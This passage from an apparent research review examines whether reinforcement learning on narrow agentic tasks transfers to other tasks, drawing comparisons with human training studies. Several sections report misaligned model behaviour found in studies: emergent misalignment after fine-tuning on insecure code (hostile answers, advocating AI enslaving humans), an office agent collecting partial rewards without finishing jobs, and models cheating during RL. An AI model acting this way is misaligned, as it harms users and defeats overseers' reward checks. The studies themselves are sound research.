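### Changing only the number of environments

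At least one study varies the number of training environments while holding the computing budget fixed. Zhu and colleagues trained models on increasing numbers of environments from a collection of 200 that present their tasks as images. Performance did not rise steadily, and sometimes it fell. They then used environments kept out of training to compare three training sets, including one with all 200 environments and one with 30 drawn evenly from the collection's existing categories.

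For the third set, they had GPT-5 identify the abilities used in recorded sessions, such as finding a target's position. They then chose 30 environments that together required all the main abilities, avoiding ones that duplicated each other or pushed the model's weights in opposite directions. The table shows results on the unseen environments for models with four and eight billion weights. Single-turn figures are success rates in percent, and multi-turn figures are average rewards on a standardised scale.

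| Training set | 4B, single-turn | 4B, multi-turn | 8B, single-turn | 8B, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 from existing categories | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 chosen by ability | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

Training on all 200 environments was about as good as training on the first set of 30, slightly worse on single-turn tasks and slightly better on multi-turn ones. The 30 chosen by ability did best everywhere. The smaller model lost most of its advantage when the researchers stopped screening out conflicting environments. The choice of environments therefore seems to matter more than their number, at least at this scale. CodeGym also suggests this. Its 32-billion-parameter model gained 7.3 points on outside tests after training on a filtered set of environments, but only 3.9 after training on the larger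 unfiltered set.

With a fixed training budget, more environments mean less practice in each, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their models may not have trained fully in some of them. The result is a fair guide for a developer with a fixed budget, but it may underestimate how much models could learn from 200 environments with more training.

Results with text are more favourable to variety. *RLVE* (2025) introduced 400 environments that generate reasoning problems, and found that adding environments consistently improved performance on unseen ones. These environments make the problems harder as the model improves, which may prevent some of the trouble Zhu's team had. When Zhu's team raised the difficulty gradually in their 30 chosen environments, the larger model's scores on unseen ones rose to 26.5 and 20.7. Images may be another reason for the difference, since mixing environments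 did more harm with images than with text.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) instead compared training sets with roughly the same number of problems. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments did better on outside mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. This only modestly supports the view that variety helps, because the two sets also differed in where the problems came from.

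All of these controlled comparisons used models far smaller than those that leading developers train. Mechanize's founders expect broad generalization only after training across thousands of environments. These results don't settle that prediction, because the plateau occurred at 200 environments in a small model, and the larger experiments that showed gains didn't vary the number of environments independently of other factors.

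## Whether training adds skills or organises existing ones

The office-trained model solved more software problems than before, although its RL tasks included no software engineering. It may have gained new abilities, or it may only have begun to use old ones more reliably, as the pretraining view holds. The difference affects how far the gains can reach, because training that just organises existing abilities can help with the broken backup only if the starting model already knows how to read logs and restart a job.

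### One attempt and many attempts

Researchers test for this by giving a model the same task many times, before and after training. A model may fail at the first attempt and succeed at the fiftieth. The usual measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

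In an invented example, the office model takes two tests before and after training.

| | Finding a lost invoice, one attempt | Repairing the backup, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 93% |
| After training | 70% | 0% | 35% | 50% |

On single attempts, the trained model does nearly six times as well as the starting model. With 100 attempts, the starting model does better because it sometimes repairs the backup, which the trained model never does. Training made one existing ability reliable and removed another. If training had instead added a new ability, so that the model went from never completing a third task to completing it in 5% of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts would have risen from 0% to 99%.

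It is hard to show that a model never succeeds at a task. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts will usually fail in all of 1,000 attempts, and even random typing would eventually produce a right answer. A claim that a model could already do something therefore needs to include the number of attempts.

### What repeated sampling showed

Dwarkesh Patel relied on work from Tsinghua University when he argued to the two Anthropic researchers that RL only makes success more frequent. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion weights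 solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. During one training run, first-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, since a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. Of 25 school-level problems that the starting model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The pattern also held in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

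Lost variety is only part of the reason a model trained with RL solves fewer problems than its starting model when both get many attempts at each problem. RL does make a model's answers less varied, but the trained model still did worse when researchers raised the randomness of its output to match the starting model's.

By contrast, a model trained to imitate the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, outperformed its starting model however many attempts each was given. The office-trained model could likewise have gained new abilities by imitating Kimi K2.6.

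These results are good evidence about the RL that researchers outside the leading companies were doing in early 2025, with fairly small models that answered in a single turn. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result, and suggested that many turns of practice in environments might. Douglas had raised the same doubt about the amount of RL.

### Solutions beyond the starting model's reach

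A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so ordinary RL has no direct way to begin on the tasks that would show a new ability. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five models and found, as expected, that ordinary RL on mathematics did not raise the average rate of success within 256 attempts, which fell by 0.5 points.

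Cai and colleagues then tried to raise the limit. They sampled each model many times to find problems at the edge of its ability, fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and ran RL on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. After three such rounds, the success rate within 256 attempts was 9.8 points higher than the starting models'. This gain can't be attributed to RL alone, since the worked solutions brought in outside knowledge, but a few dozen solutions is very little imitation for a gain of that size. They also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled RL, without a teacher's solutions, extended what a model could solve.

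Another reply is that RL builds new skills by combining old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with 25 small functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so a model could not have learned about them in pretraining. They first taught an eight-billion-parameter Llama model what each function did, then used RL on problems that applied two functions in turn. Finally, they tested the model on combinations of functions that it had not combined during RL.

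Success on problems with three functions rose from about 5% to 30%, and on problems with four from 1% to 15%. RL on single functions left both rates near zero, as did repeated fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to the two-function problems, which never got above 2.6% with three functions. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, which the starting model could often solve anyway, the lead shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. Yuan and colleagues think that earlier result came partly from testing models on problems already within reach, so there was little need for RL to build new skills.

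The skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew the basics of Countdown solved 17% of the three-number puzzles. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL on combined string functions raised it to 35%, although neither kind of RL included Countdown. This far transfer in content depended on already knowing the basics of Countdown. A model that had learned to combine string functions but had not been taught those basics failed completely.

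Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, observed such combinations forming in a small model that rewrote strings of symbols. RL first made the single steps more reliable, then joined steps that belonged together into valid shortcuts, which the model reused. Taatgen's theory of human skill describes much the same process. In another experiment, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to simplify logic circuits. After training, it found compact solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training.

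Other experiments found limits to this. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills produced strong gains on each, but the models mostly failed when a problem required two of them together, which agrees with the failure of RL on single functions. *Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan's results. It found that RL could extend a model's ability from chains of two sub-problems to chains of three to five, but only if the model had seen some chains during supervised fine-tuning. Otherwise RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each sub-problem. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, likewise found that RL maintained the ability to combine steps but did not deepen it. The results may differ because Yuan's Llama model had probably been trained on ordinary code with nested functions.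 It could already solve some two-function problems, which gave RL correct answers to reinforce.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial tasks, which make it possible to know what a model had already learned. Some support also comes from ordinary mathematics. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three to 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after RL on the separate problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improved the single skills, while training on single skills carried over much less well to combinations. These results suggest training office agents on whole workflows.

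### Single steps and patterns across steps

Whether training has given an agent a new ability or made an old one more reliable depends on whether one measures single steps or whole jobs. Suppose a job takes 40 steps, and the agent completes each one 80% of the time, independently of the others. It then completes the whole job about once in 7,500 attempts, so even 256 attempts would usually all fail. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the agent completes the job 67% of the time. Judged by repeated sampling, it has gained a new ability, even though it could already do each step most of the time.

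Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, make a similar distinction for agents that work by typed commands. They use "skill" for carrying out one step correctly, such as writing a valid search command or installing a package. A "behaviour" is a pattern across steps, such as looking around before acting, checking the result before finishing, or dropping an approach that keeps failing. They hypothesise that pretraining and fine-tuning supply the skills, while RL mainly shapes the behaviours by which agents choose and combine them.

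The researchers fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on recorded sessions, then trained it with RL, and compared its sessions on 589 test tasks before and after the RL. Another AI model marked which of 60 skills appeared in each session. Skills that were rare before RL stayed rare, and skills that had appeared together still did (a correlation of 0.83). However, RL changed which tasks the model used similar sets of skills for (a correlation of only 0.27). That fits the hypothesis that RL organises existing skills, but two runs of the same model would also differ somewhat, so the 0.27 is hard to interpret by itself.

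The researchers also tried to predict from each session whether the agent had solved the task. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on twelve features of the agent's behaviour scored 0.64 before RL and 0.74 after. Predictions based on the list of skills present scored about 0.55 both times.

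The comparison is not quite even, because the list records whether a skill appeared in a session but not how well the agent used it. A badly written search command still counts as searching. Predicting success also doesn't show what causes it. An agent stuck on a hard task will repeat itself, so repetition would predict failure even if it did no harm.

Yao and colleagues tested whether agents' habits cause success, which few studies of those habits have done. Checking before finishing and avoiding repetition were the two best predictors of success, so they added each to the reward in a separate training run. Both rewards changed the behaviour they targeted, but only penalising repetition improved test scores. The researchers concluded that checking correlates with success but does not directly cause it. This weakens the case that the office-trained model solved more software problems because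 it tested its work more often.

If RL works by reinforcing behaviours, a faulty grader reinforces the wrong ones. Yao and colleagues examined a public collection of about 15,000 terminal environments and found at least one fault, such as a weak test or a mismatched task description, in more than 60% of them. They removed the faulty environments, then any that GPT-5.4 failed twice, which left about 3,500. Training models with 2 to 27 billion weights on these environments, rather than on the full collection, produced gains that were on average 106% larger on one terminal benchmark and 30% larger on another.

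Those percentages may represent only a few points. The filter removed the hardest tasks along with the faulty ones, and the scores for the full collection came from its developers' report. Still, the result agrees with the experiments by Zhu's team and with CodeGym, where a selected set of environments also beat a larger one.

The breadth of the model's skills before RL also mattered. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of sessions and one fine-tuned on a diverse set of the same size scored similarly at first, but after identical RL, the model fine-tuned on diverse sessions scored much higher. This result for agents parallels the Countdown result.

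In their last experiment, Yao and colleagues sorted the terminal tasks into eight categories and trained on only two, debugging and system administration. Success in those two rose by an average of 14 points. In the six untrained categories, including data processing and security, it rose by 17 points, 79% of the gain there from training on all eight. The transfer ratio is about 1.2, far higher than in any of the experiments between environments. However, all eight categories share one harness and one style of task, so learning something as simple as when to end a session could have raised success in all of them.

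### Rewards that carry no information

Simple changes of this kind can be surprisingly large. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with five different rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard test.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
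| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer placed in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss, regardless of whether they were right, produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Shao and colleagues later traced this to the cap on each update, which limits the ratio between an action's new and old probability. With a limit of 20%, an action that the model takes 1% of the time can rise only to 1.2% in one update, while an action it takes 90% of the time can never reach the limit, because that would require a probability of 108%. Random rewards can therefore push a model further towards what it already does most often.

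This model mostly wrote out its reasoning as computer code, without running it. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards, and answers with code were right more often (60.9%, compared with 28.0%). But this shift can't explain the whole gain. If those two accuracies had stayed the same, going from 65% to 90% would have raised the score by about 8 points, and using code every time would have raised it by 11.5.

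Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. On a 2025 competition with questions newer than the models, correct rewards clearly outperformed the others even for Qwen, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Qwen may have seen the older test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards make the model switch to recalling stored answers.

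Memorised tests cannot fully explain the gains either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions both the cap and contamination as explanations, and links the gains to how strong the model already is. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They applied the same RL, with correct or random rewards, to copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model saved at different points in its original training.

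| Copy of the model | Score before RL | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | Near zero | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Early in midtraining | 13.5% | Large | 26.8 |

The last figure is an average over eight runs, four of which ended between 59% and 77.5%. At most other points in midtraining, random rewards raised the score by less than 10 percentage points on average, and at some they lowered it.

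Mao and colleagues replaced the problems in RL training with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised the score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The model had no problems to solve and no information about right answers, so the training can hardly have taught it arithmetic and must have helped it use what it already knew.

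### Comparing with an uninformative reward

An untouched copy of the starting model can't reveal an effect like this. Training gets a model used to a format, which includes how to state an answer, how long to work and when to stop. That can raise scores on any test with a similar format and look like far transfer. In studies of people, an active control group deals with the corresponding problem. The counterpart for models is a copy trained on the same tasks in the same harness for the same number of steps, with rewards assigned at random. The part of the transfer that comes from learning which attempts work is then

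held-out gain with real rewards − held-out gain with random rewards

If real rewards raised the office model's success on the backup by 6 points and random rewards raised it by 5, only 1 point would be evidence that skill at office work had carried over. Subtracting the gain from random rewards in the same way leaves 7.7 of the 29.1 points Qwen gained on MATH-500. Yuan's experiment allows a similar comparison with RL on single functions, which used the same format but didn't train the skill in question. Subtracting the gain from that training leaves about 15 of the 18 points gained on Countdown, so this is one of the more convincing cases of transfer.

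This comparison would be especially useful for terminal agents, whose scores rose as much in untrained categories as in trained ones. It would also be useful for the office model, whose reward gave partial credit for effort. Training a copy of that model with rewards only for making tool calls and finishing normally would show how much of its gain on software tasks came from those two behaviours.

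Subtracting the score change of a copy trained with random rewards can exaggerate the transfer, because random rewards make some models worse. Results also vary so much between runs that the comparison needs more than one such copy, and each takes about as much compute to train as the model it is meant to check.

An easier first step is to test the starting model fairly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu point out that several RL studies understated the starting model's score, and that a trained model should at least beat the starting model prompted with a few worked examples. If a better prompt raises the score on the backup job as much as office training does, the starting model already had the skill.

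## How far the human findings apply to models

Research on people suggests a simple argument against expecting much from narrow agentic training:

1. Narrow practice rarely produces far transfer in people.
2. Language models learn in relevantly similar ways.
3. Narrow training will therefore rarely produce far transfer in models.

The meta-analyses of cognitive training support the first premise well, but the second is much less certain. A difference between models and people matters here only if it affects why practice fails to transfer. Sala and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of shared features between tasks, meaning both how a task looks and the concepts it requires. They add that even experts do significantly worse when they move to another branch of their own field. If models also learn mainly what the trained tasks contain, the human findings are a reasonable guide.

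### Where models resemble people

Gains in models also shrink as tasks share less with the training task. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), RL on mathematics improved performance on unseen mathematics tests, from school problems to competitions. It barely helped with programming and science questions, and it made larger models worse at logic puzzles.

You may not be able to tell from two tasks' subjects what they have in common. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of subject and method separately. The researchers had an AI model write 2,000 problems, half in probability and half in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting arrangements). Within each subject, the solutions to half the problems rely on a quantity that stays constant, and the other half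 count the same collection in two ways. The researchers fine-tuned five small models on worked solutions from one of these four groups at a time. Models trained on problems that shared only the test problems' method scored 10.8 points higher on average than models trained on problems that shared only their subject. In a second experiment, with two other subjects and two other methods, the advantage was 14.3 points. Training on the same method gave the higher score in all 40 comparisons across the two experiments.

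The problems on the same subject were closer in wording to the test problems, yet they helped less. In one model, they lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points, while problems with the same method raised them by 9.9. Thorndike counted ideas of method among his identical elements, so his theory could account for this result. But the experiment trained models to imitate written solutions, and Goudarzi and colleagues kept only problems that the AI model naturally solved by the intended method, which made their data tidier than most training data.

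Weak comparisons also inflate results in both fields. Random rewards can produce much of a gain that looks like learning, and comparing against a passive control group can mislead in the same way in studies of people. Mehta and colleagues point out that testing a model on new tasks from its training environment has a similar weakness, because those tasks share the environment's quirks, such as its tool format and the way its grader reads answers. In an early version of their office training, which rewarded the first parts of an attempt, the model learned to collect those rewards instead of finishing the job.

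Sala and colleagues also point out that people who excel in several fields often do so because they learn quickly, not because one field helped with another. Strong models likewise do well on many tests at once, but this is not evidence that training for one test improved performance on the others.

### Where models differ from people

Pretraining has already covered many of the tasks that researchers use to test for transfer. The broken backup has little in common with a calendar, but a pretrained model has probably read many logs and shell commands. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, examined how much this exposure matters. They trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with different settings, such as a zoo or a school, so they knew everything the models had read. Pretraining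 covered one setting thoroughly, with problems of up to 20 operations, but included only the simplest two-operation problems from another. The researchers then ran RL on both settings equally.

RL failed in the second setting when that setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data. At 1%, RL succeeded there, even on problems with 20 operations. This shows that a little earlier exposure can determine whether later training works. It was not a test of transfer to an untrained setting, because RL gave the models direct practice in the second setting.

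People also bring earlier knowledge to an experiment. But an adult who signs up for working-memory training already uses decades of reading and arithmetic fairly reliably, so five weeks of exercises can bring out little unused knowledge. A pretrained model often fails at tasks it has partly learned, and training can raise its scores on many of them at once without it learning much that is new. Broad gains are therefore compatible with the model's new learning being narrow.

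Training can also weaken a model's other abilities. Sala and colleagues assumed that cognitive training cannot make people worse at other things, but Liu and colleagues saw their fine-tuned model get worse in every environment it had not trained in. How much a model loses depends partly on the training method. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning quickly introduced highly specialised features (patterns of internal activity), while RL made more limited changes and largely preserved existing features. Mehta and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, partly because earlier research had found that this causes less forgetting. Even so, their model's scores fell slightly on two parts of their function-calling benchmark, although its overall score rose.

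The human findings are a fair guide to how far a newly learned skill will generalize, but a poor guide to how a model's other scores will change. Training may raise those scores by bringing out abilities the model already had, or lower them by damaging those abilities.

Even where a skill doesn't transfer to distant tasks, this matters much less to a developer than to a school, because the developer trains the skill once and every copy of the model then has it, while a school must teach each student. Copying also spreads any fault the training introduces to every place the model is used.

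### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow fault can make it misbehave in unrelated areas. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, recommending a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband and claiming that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

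Betley and colleagues infer from two comparisons that the apparent intent behind the insecure code matters as well as the code itself. Models trained on secure code did not show the same misalignment, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to use in teaching. Similarity to the training data also mattered, since the model gave more misaligned answers when a question asked for the answer in a code format.

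Later work has confirmed the effect, though it now looks less uniform. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts the rate in the original experiments at only 6% on a broader set of 48 questions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect by training a model on risky financial advice. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse the effect and even protect the model from further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the protection disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. They concluded that the effect is brittle.

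The broadest test so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded test questions from the same field as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control copy on good answers to the same prompts, and the control copies hardly changed. Their measure is

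shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.079 in Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. The last two are the newest models in the test, which is encouraging, but deception in Gemma-4-31B still shifted by 0.425. Qwen3.8-27B may have escaped for a technical reason, since the fine-tuning method left important parts of most of its layers untouched. At the other extreme, Ministral-3-14B lost almost seven points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be plain error.

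Training these models on the insecure code that started this research produced almost no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, although it did increase discrimination. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so the exact ranking of models could change if the training were repeated. The effect is well established, but there is no reason to expect a rate of 20% from an arbitrary model and dataset.

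### Whether dispositions spread further than skills

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, such as checking one's work or deceiving people. There is good reason to expect dispositions to spread further than skills, because a pretrained model already knows enough to give bad advice about money, health or marriage, whereas repairing a backup requires knowledge of backups that practice with calendars doesn't provide.

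Experiments on models' internals support this explanation. The persona subspace study found that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data shared a small set of internal patterns, which were already present before fine-tuning. Removing these patterns from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal response to questions before fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterward. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a character that the model could already imitate.

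The office-trained model is a more benign example, since its habit of testing code grew much more on software tasks than its success rate did. That doesn't prove the disposition generalized further than the skill, because dispositions may be easier to display. Running a test takes one command, while fixing a program takes a long series of correct decisions. Likewise, a single bad sentence can make an answer misaligned.

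A fair experiment would measure how well a model can already do a series of increasingly different tasks, teach it a disposition and a skill in the same environment, and then test how far each spreads across those tasks. Until someone runs it, the best guess is that dispositions spread further than skills, mostly because they draw on abilities the model already has. If so, agentic training could change a model's behavior on tasks where it adds no skill. Domingues and colleagues cite studies in which models that learned to cheat during RL became misaligned more broadly, so a faulty grader could do harm well outside its own environment.

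### Putting the gains on a common scale

Since studies of people report standard deviations and studies of agents report success rates, it is tempting to convert one into the other. Meta-analysts have a standard formula for doing so:

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3 ÷ π

The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, and the odds ratio is the odds after training divided by the odds before. The formula assumes that each success or failure reflects an underlying quantity with a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution. The factor √3 ÷ π, about 0.55, converts the result into standard deviations of that quantity.

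The following calculation is only an illustration, and Mehta and colleagues did not make it. It uses their office-trained model's success rates before and after training, on new office tasks and on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro.

office tasks: odds ratio = (0.275 ÷ 0.725) ÷ (0.100 ÷ 0.900) = 3.41, so d = 0.68

SWE-Bench Pro: odds ratio = (0.263 ÷ 0.737) ÷ (0.205 ÷ 0.795) = 1.38, so d = 0.18

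The amount of apparent transfer depends on the scale used. Across all five outside benchmarks, d averages 0.14, which is 0.21 times its value on office tasks. In percentage points, the ratio is 0.31. With only 40 office tasks, the 95% interval for d on those tasks runs from about 0 to 1.4, assuming the results before and after training are independent.

The 0.68 is not comparable to the 0.57 that Cogmed users gained on memory tests resembling their exercises, nor is the 0.18 comparable to the near-zero far transfer in people, because the standard deviations measure different things. In a study of people, the standard deviation describes how much people differ from one another, so an effect of 0.18 moves the average trained person slightly up the ranking of untrained people. On SWE-Bench Pro, one model attempted 731 tasks before and after training, so there is no population of models to rank,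 and the spread comes mostly from how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

The designers of a benchmark can change d without changing the model. Suppose training lets a model handle tasks one step harder on some scale of difficulty. If the benchmark's tasks have a standard deviation of two steps, d is about 0.5. If the designers add many very easy and very hard tasks, and the standard deviation rises to five steps, the same improvement gives a d of about 0.2.

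The nearest equivalent to a population of people might be a set of copies trained from different random seeds, but using their spread gives a very different effect size from the formula. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RL on school mathematics raised a small model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 47.95 to an average of 49.96 over three runs. The formula gives a d of 0.04 for this gain, whereas dividing the gain by the standard deviation between the runs, 0.36 points, gives more than 5. Neither figure is comparable with an effect in people.

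### What a meta-analysis of models would need

Human and model findings can be compared only in their patterns, such as how quickly gains fall off as tasks become less alike. Estimating that rate for models would take a proper meta-analysis, which would need better studies than most of those available.

Researchers would have to repeat their training runs. With one version of the RL method in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch*, scores on a science test averaged 69.8 over three runs, down from 72.6 before training, with a standard deviation of 6.3. Someone who did only one run could easily have reported a gain. Liu and colleagues averaged the last four saved copies of the model from each of their three runs, which is a sensible minimum.

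Studies that start from the same model aren't independent, however many times each one repeats its runs. Fifty experiments that all start from Qwen2.5 are a little like fifty experiments on the same person. An analyst should group results by starting model and check whether the conclusions hold in each group, then do the same with results grouped by test environment, since many studies share popular ones such as ALFWorld.

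Researchers should also decide how far apart the tasks are before seeing any results. Otherwise they can call a task "near" because training helped with it. Similarity of wording is a poor measure, as the experiment with mathematical methods showed. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes a more useful procedure, which could produce evidence against the shared-elements theory. Before training, the researcher lists the steps that a task requires, tests whether the starting model can do each one separately, and samples many full attempts to see whether it ever completes the task. If the model completes the task but fails the tests of individual steps, the list is probably wrong.

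The design used by Goudarzi and colleagues would also help. Each group of problems served once as the same-method training set and once as the same-subject training set, so the overall result could not have arisen just because one group was better training material. Agent researchers could cross applications with workflows in the same way.

A meta-analysis of model training should give declines in performance as much attention as gains. It should include every test the researchers ran, with the scores before and after training, the number of tasks, and any parts of a benchmark that got worse. Excluding strongly negative estimates may be defensible in studies of people, but in studies of models it would hide one of the main effects of training. Each study would also need a comparison copy of the model trained with uninformative rewards, and some measure of conduct as well as skill.

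Finally, researchers should measure how quickly a model learns the next skill. They could train both the office model and its starting model on backup repairs until each succeeds half the time, then calculate

saving = 1 − (training steps after office work ÷ training steps without it)

If the office model needs 60 steps to learn to repair a backup and the starting model needs 100, the saving is 40%, even if neither could do it at first. A negative saving would mean office training had slowed the model's learning. The small Hanabi model learned the game in about half the usual number of steps after practising puzzles, which suggests that such savings can be large.

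No meta-analysis of this kind seems to exist yet. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) comes closest, but it reports one set of experiments and does not pool independent studies. Its researchers fine-tuned models on one task in one language, then tested them on other combinations of task and language, averaging results over several seeds. They separated cases where only the language changed, only the task changed, or both changed, and recorded how often scores rose and by how much. A similar study of agents could vary the application, the interface and the kind of work.

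## What a benchmark gain tells a forecaster

Forecasters rarely have a controlled experiment. They see that a new model scores higher than the last one on some benchmark, and they have to guess what else it does better. If the benchmark covers office work, the model may have become more capable in general, in which case it should also be better at repairing backups and at many jobs nobody has tested. Or its developer may have trained it on similar office tasks, and it may have improved only at that kind of work.

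Usually both are partly true, which a simple equation can express:

gain on a benchmark = sensitivity × rise in general ability + gain from task-specific training

A benchmark's sensitivity is how strongly its scores respond to general ability, meaning whatever raises performance across unlike tasks. General ability includes the effects of better pretraining and any far transfer from training on office tasks.

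Suppose the office score rises by 12 points, and each one-point rise in general ability raises that score by one point. General ability may have risen by 12 points with office training adding nothing, or by 2 points with office training adding the other 10. The office score alone can't show how much each contributed. Adding more office questions would measure the total gain more precisely, but it wouldn't separate the two contributions.

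A benchmark that no developer has trained for supplies another equation, in which the training term is zero. Suppose the same model gains 3 points on a benchmark about planning crop rotations. If that benchmark is as sensitive to general ability as the office benchmark, general ability contributed 3 points to the office gain and office training contributed 9. If it is only half as sensitive, each contributed 6. But if the developer secretly trained on farm planning and 2 of the 3 points came from that, general ability contributed only 1 point to the office gain, assuming equal sensitivity, and a forecaster unaware of the training would overestimate how much general ability rose.

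The equation oversimplifies, because training on office tasks might help with bookkeeping but not with growing crops. A forecaster would want several benchmarks that the training did not target, some close to the trained work and some far from it.

### One dimension behind many benchmarks

Scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model's ECI predicts its scores on the individual benchmarks well.

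Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for what a single number leaves out. This method finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The largest component accounts for about half of the variation and gives similar positive weights to tests of science, mathematics, programming and games. Many models lacked scores on some tests, so the analysis filled them in from models with similar results, which may have made this component look somewhat stronger than it is.

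Only one other component was larger than random data would produce, and the margin was small. Doing well on agentic tasks raises a model's score on this component, while doing well on visual tasks or very hard mathematics lowers it. Epoch calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models are all Claude models and the five lowest are all OpenAI's. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch takes this as slight evidence that there are limits to how far skills generalize.

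Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

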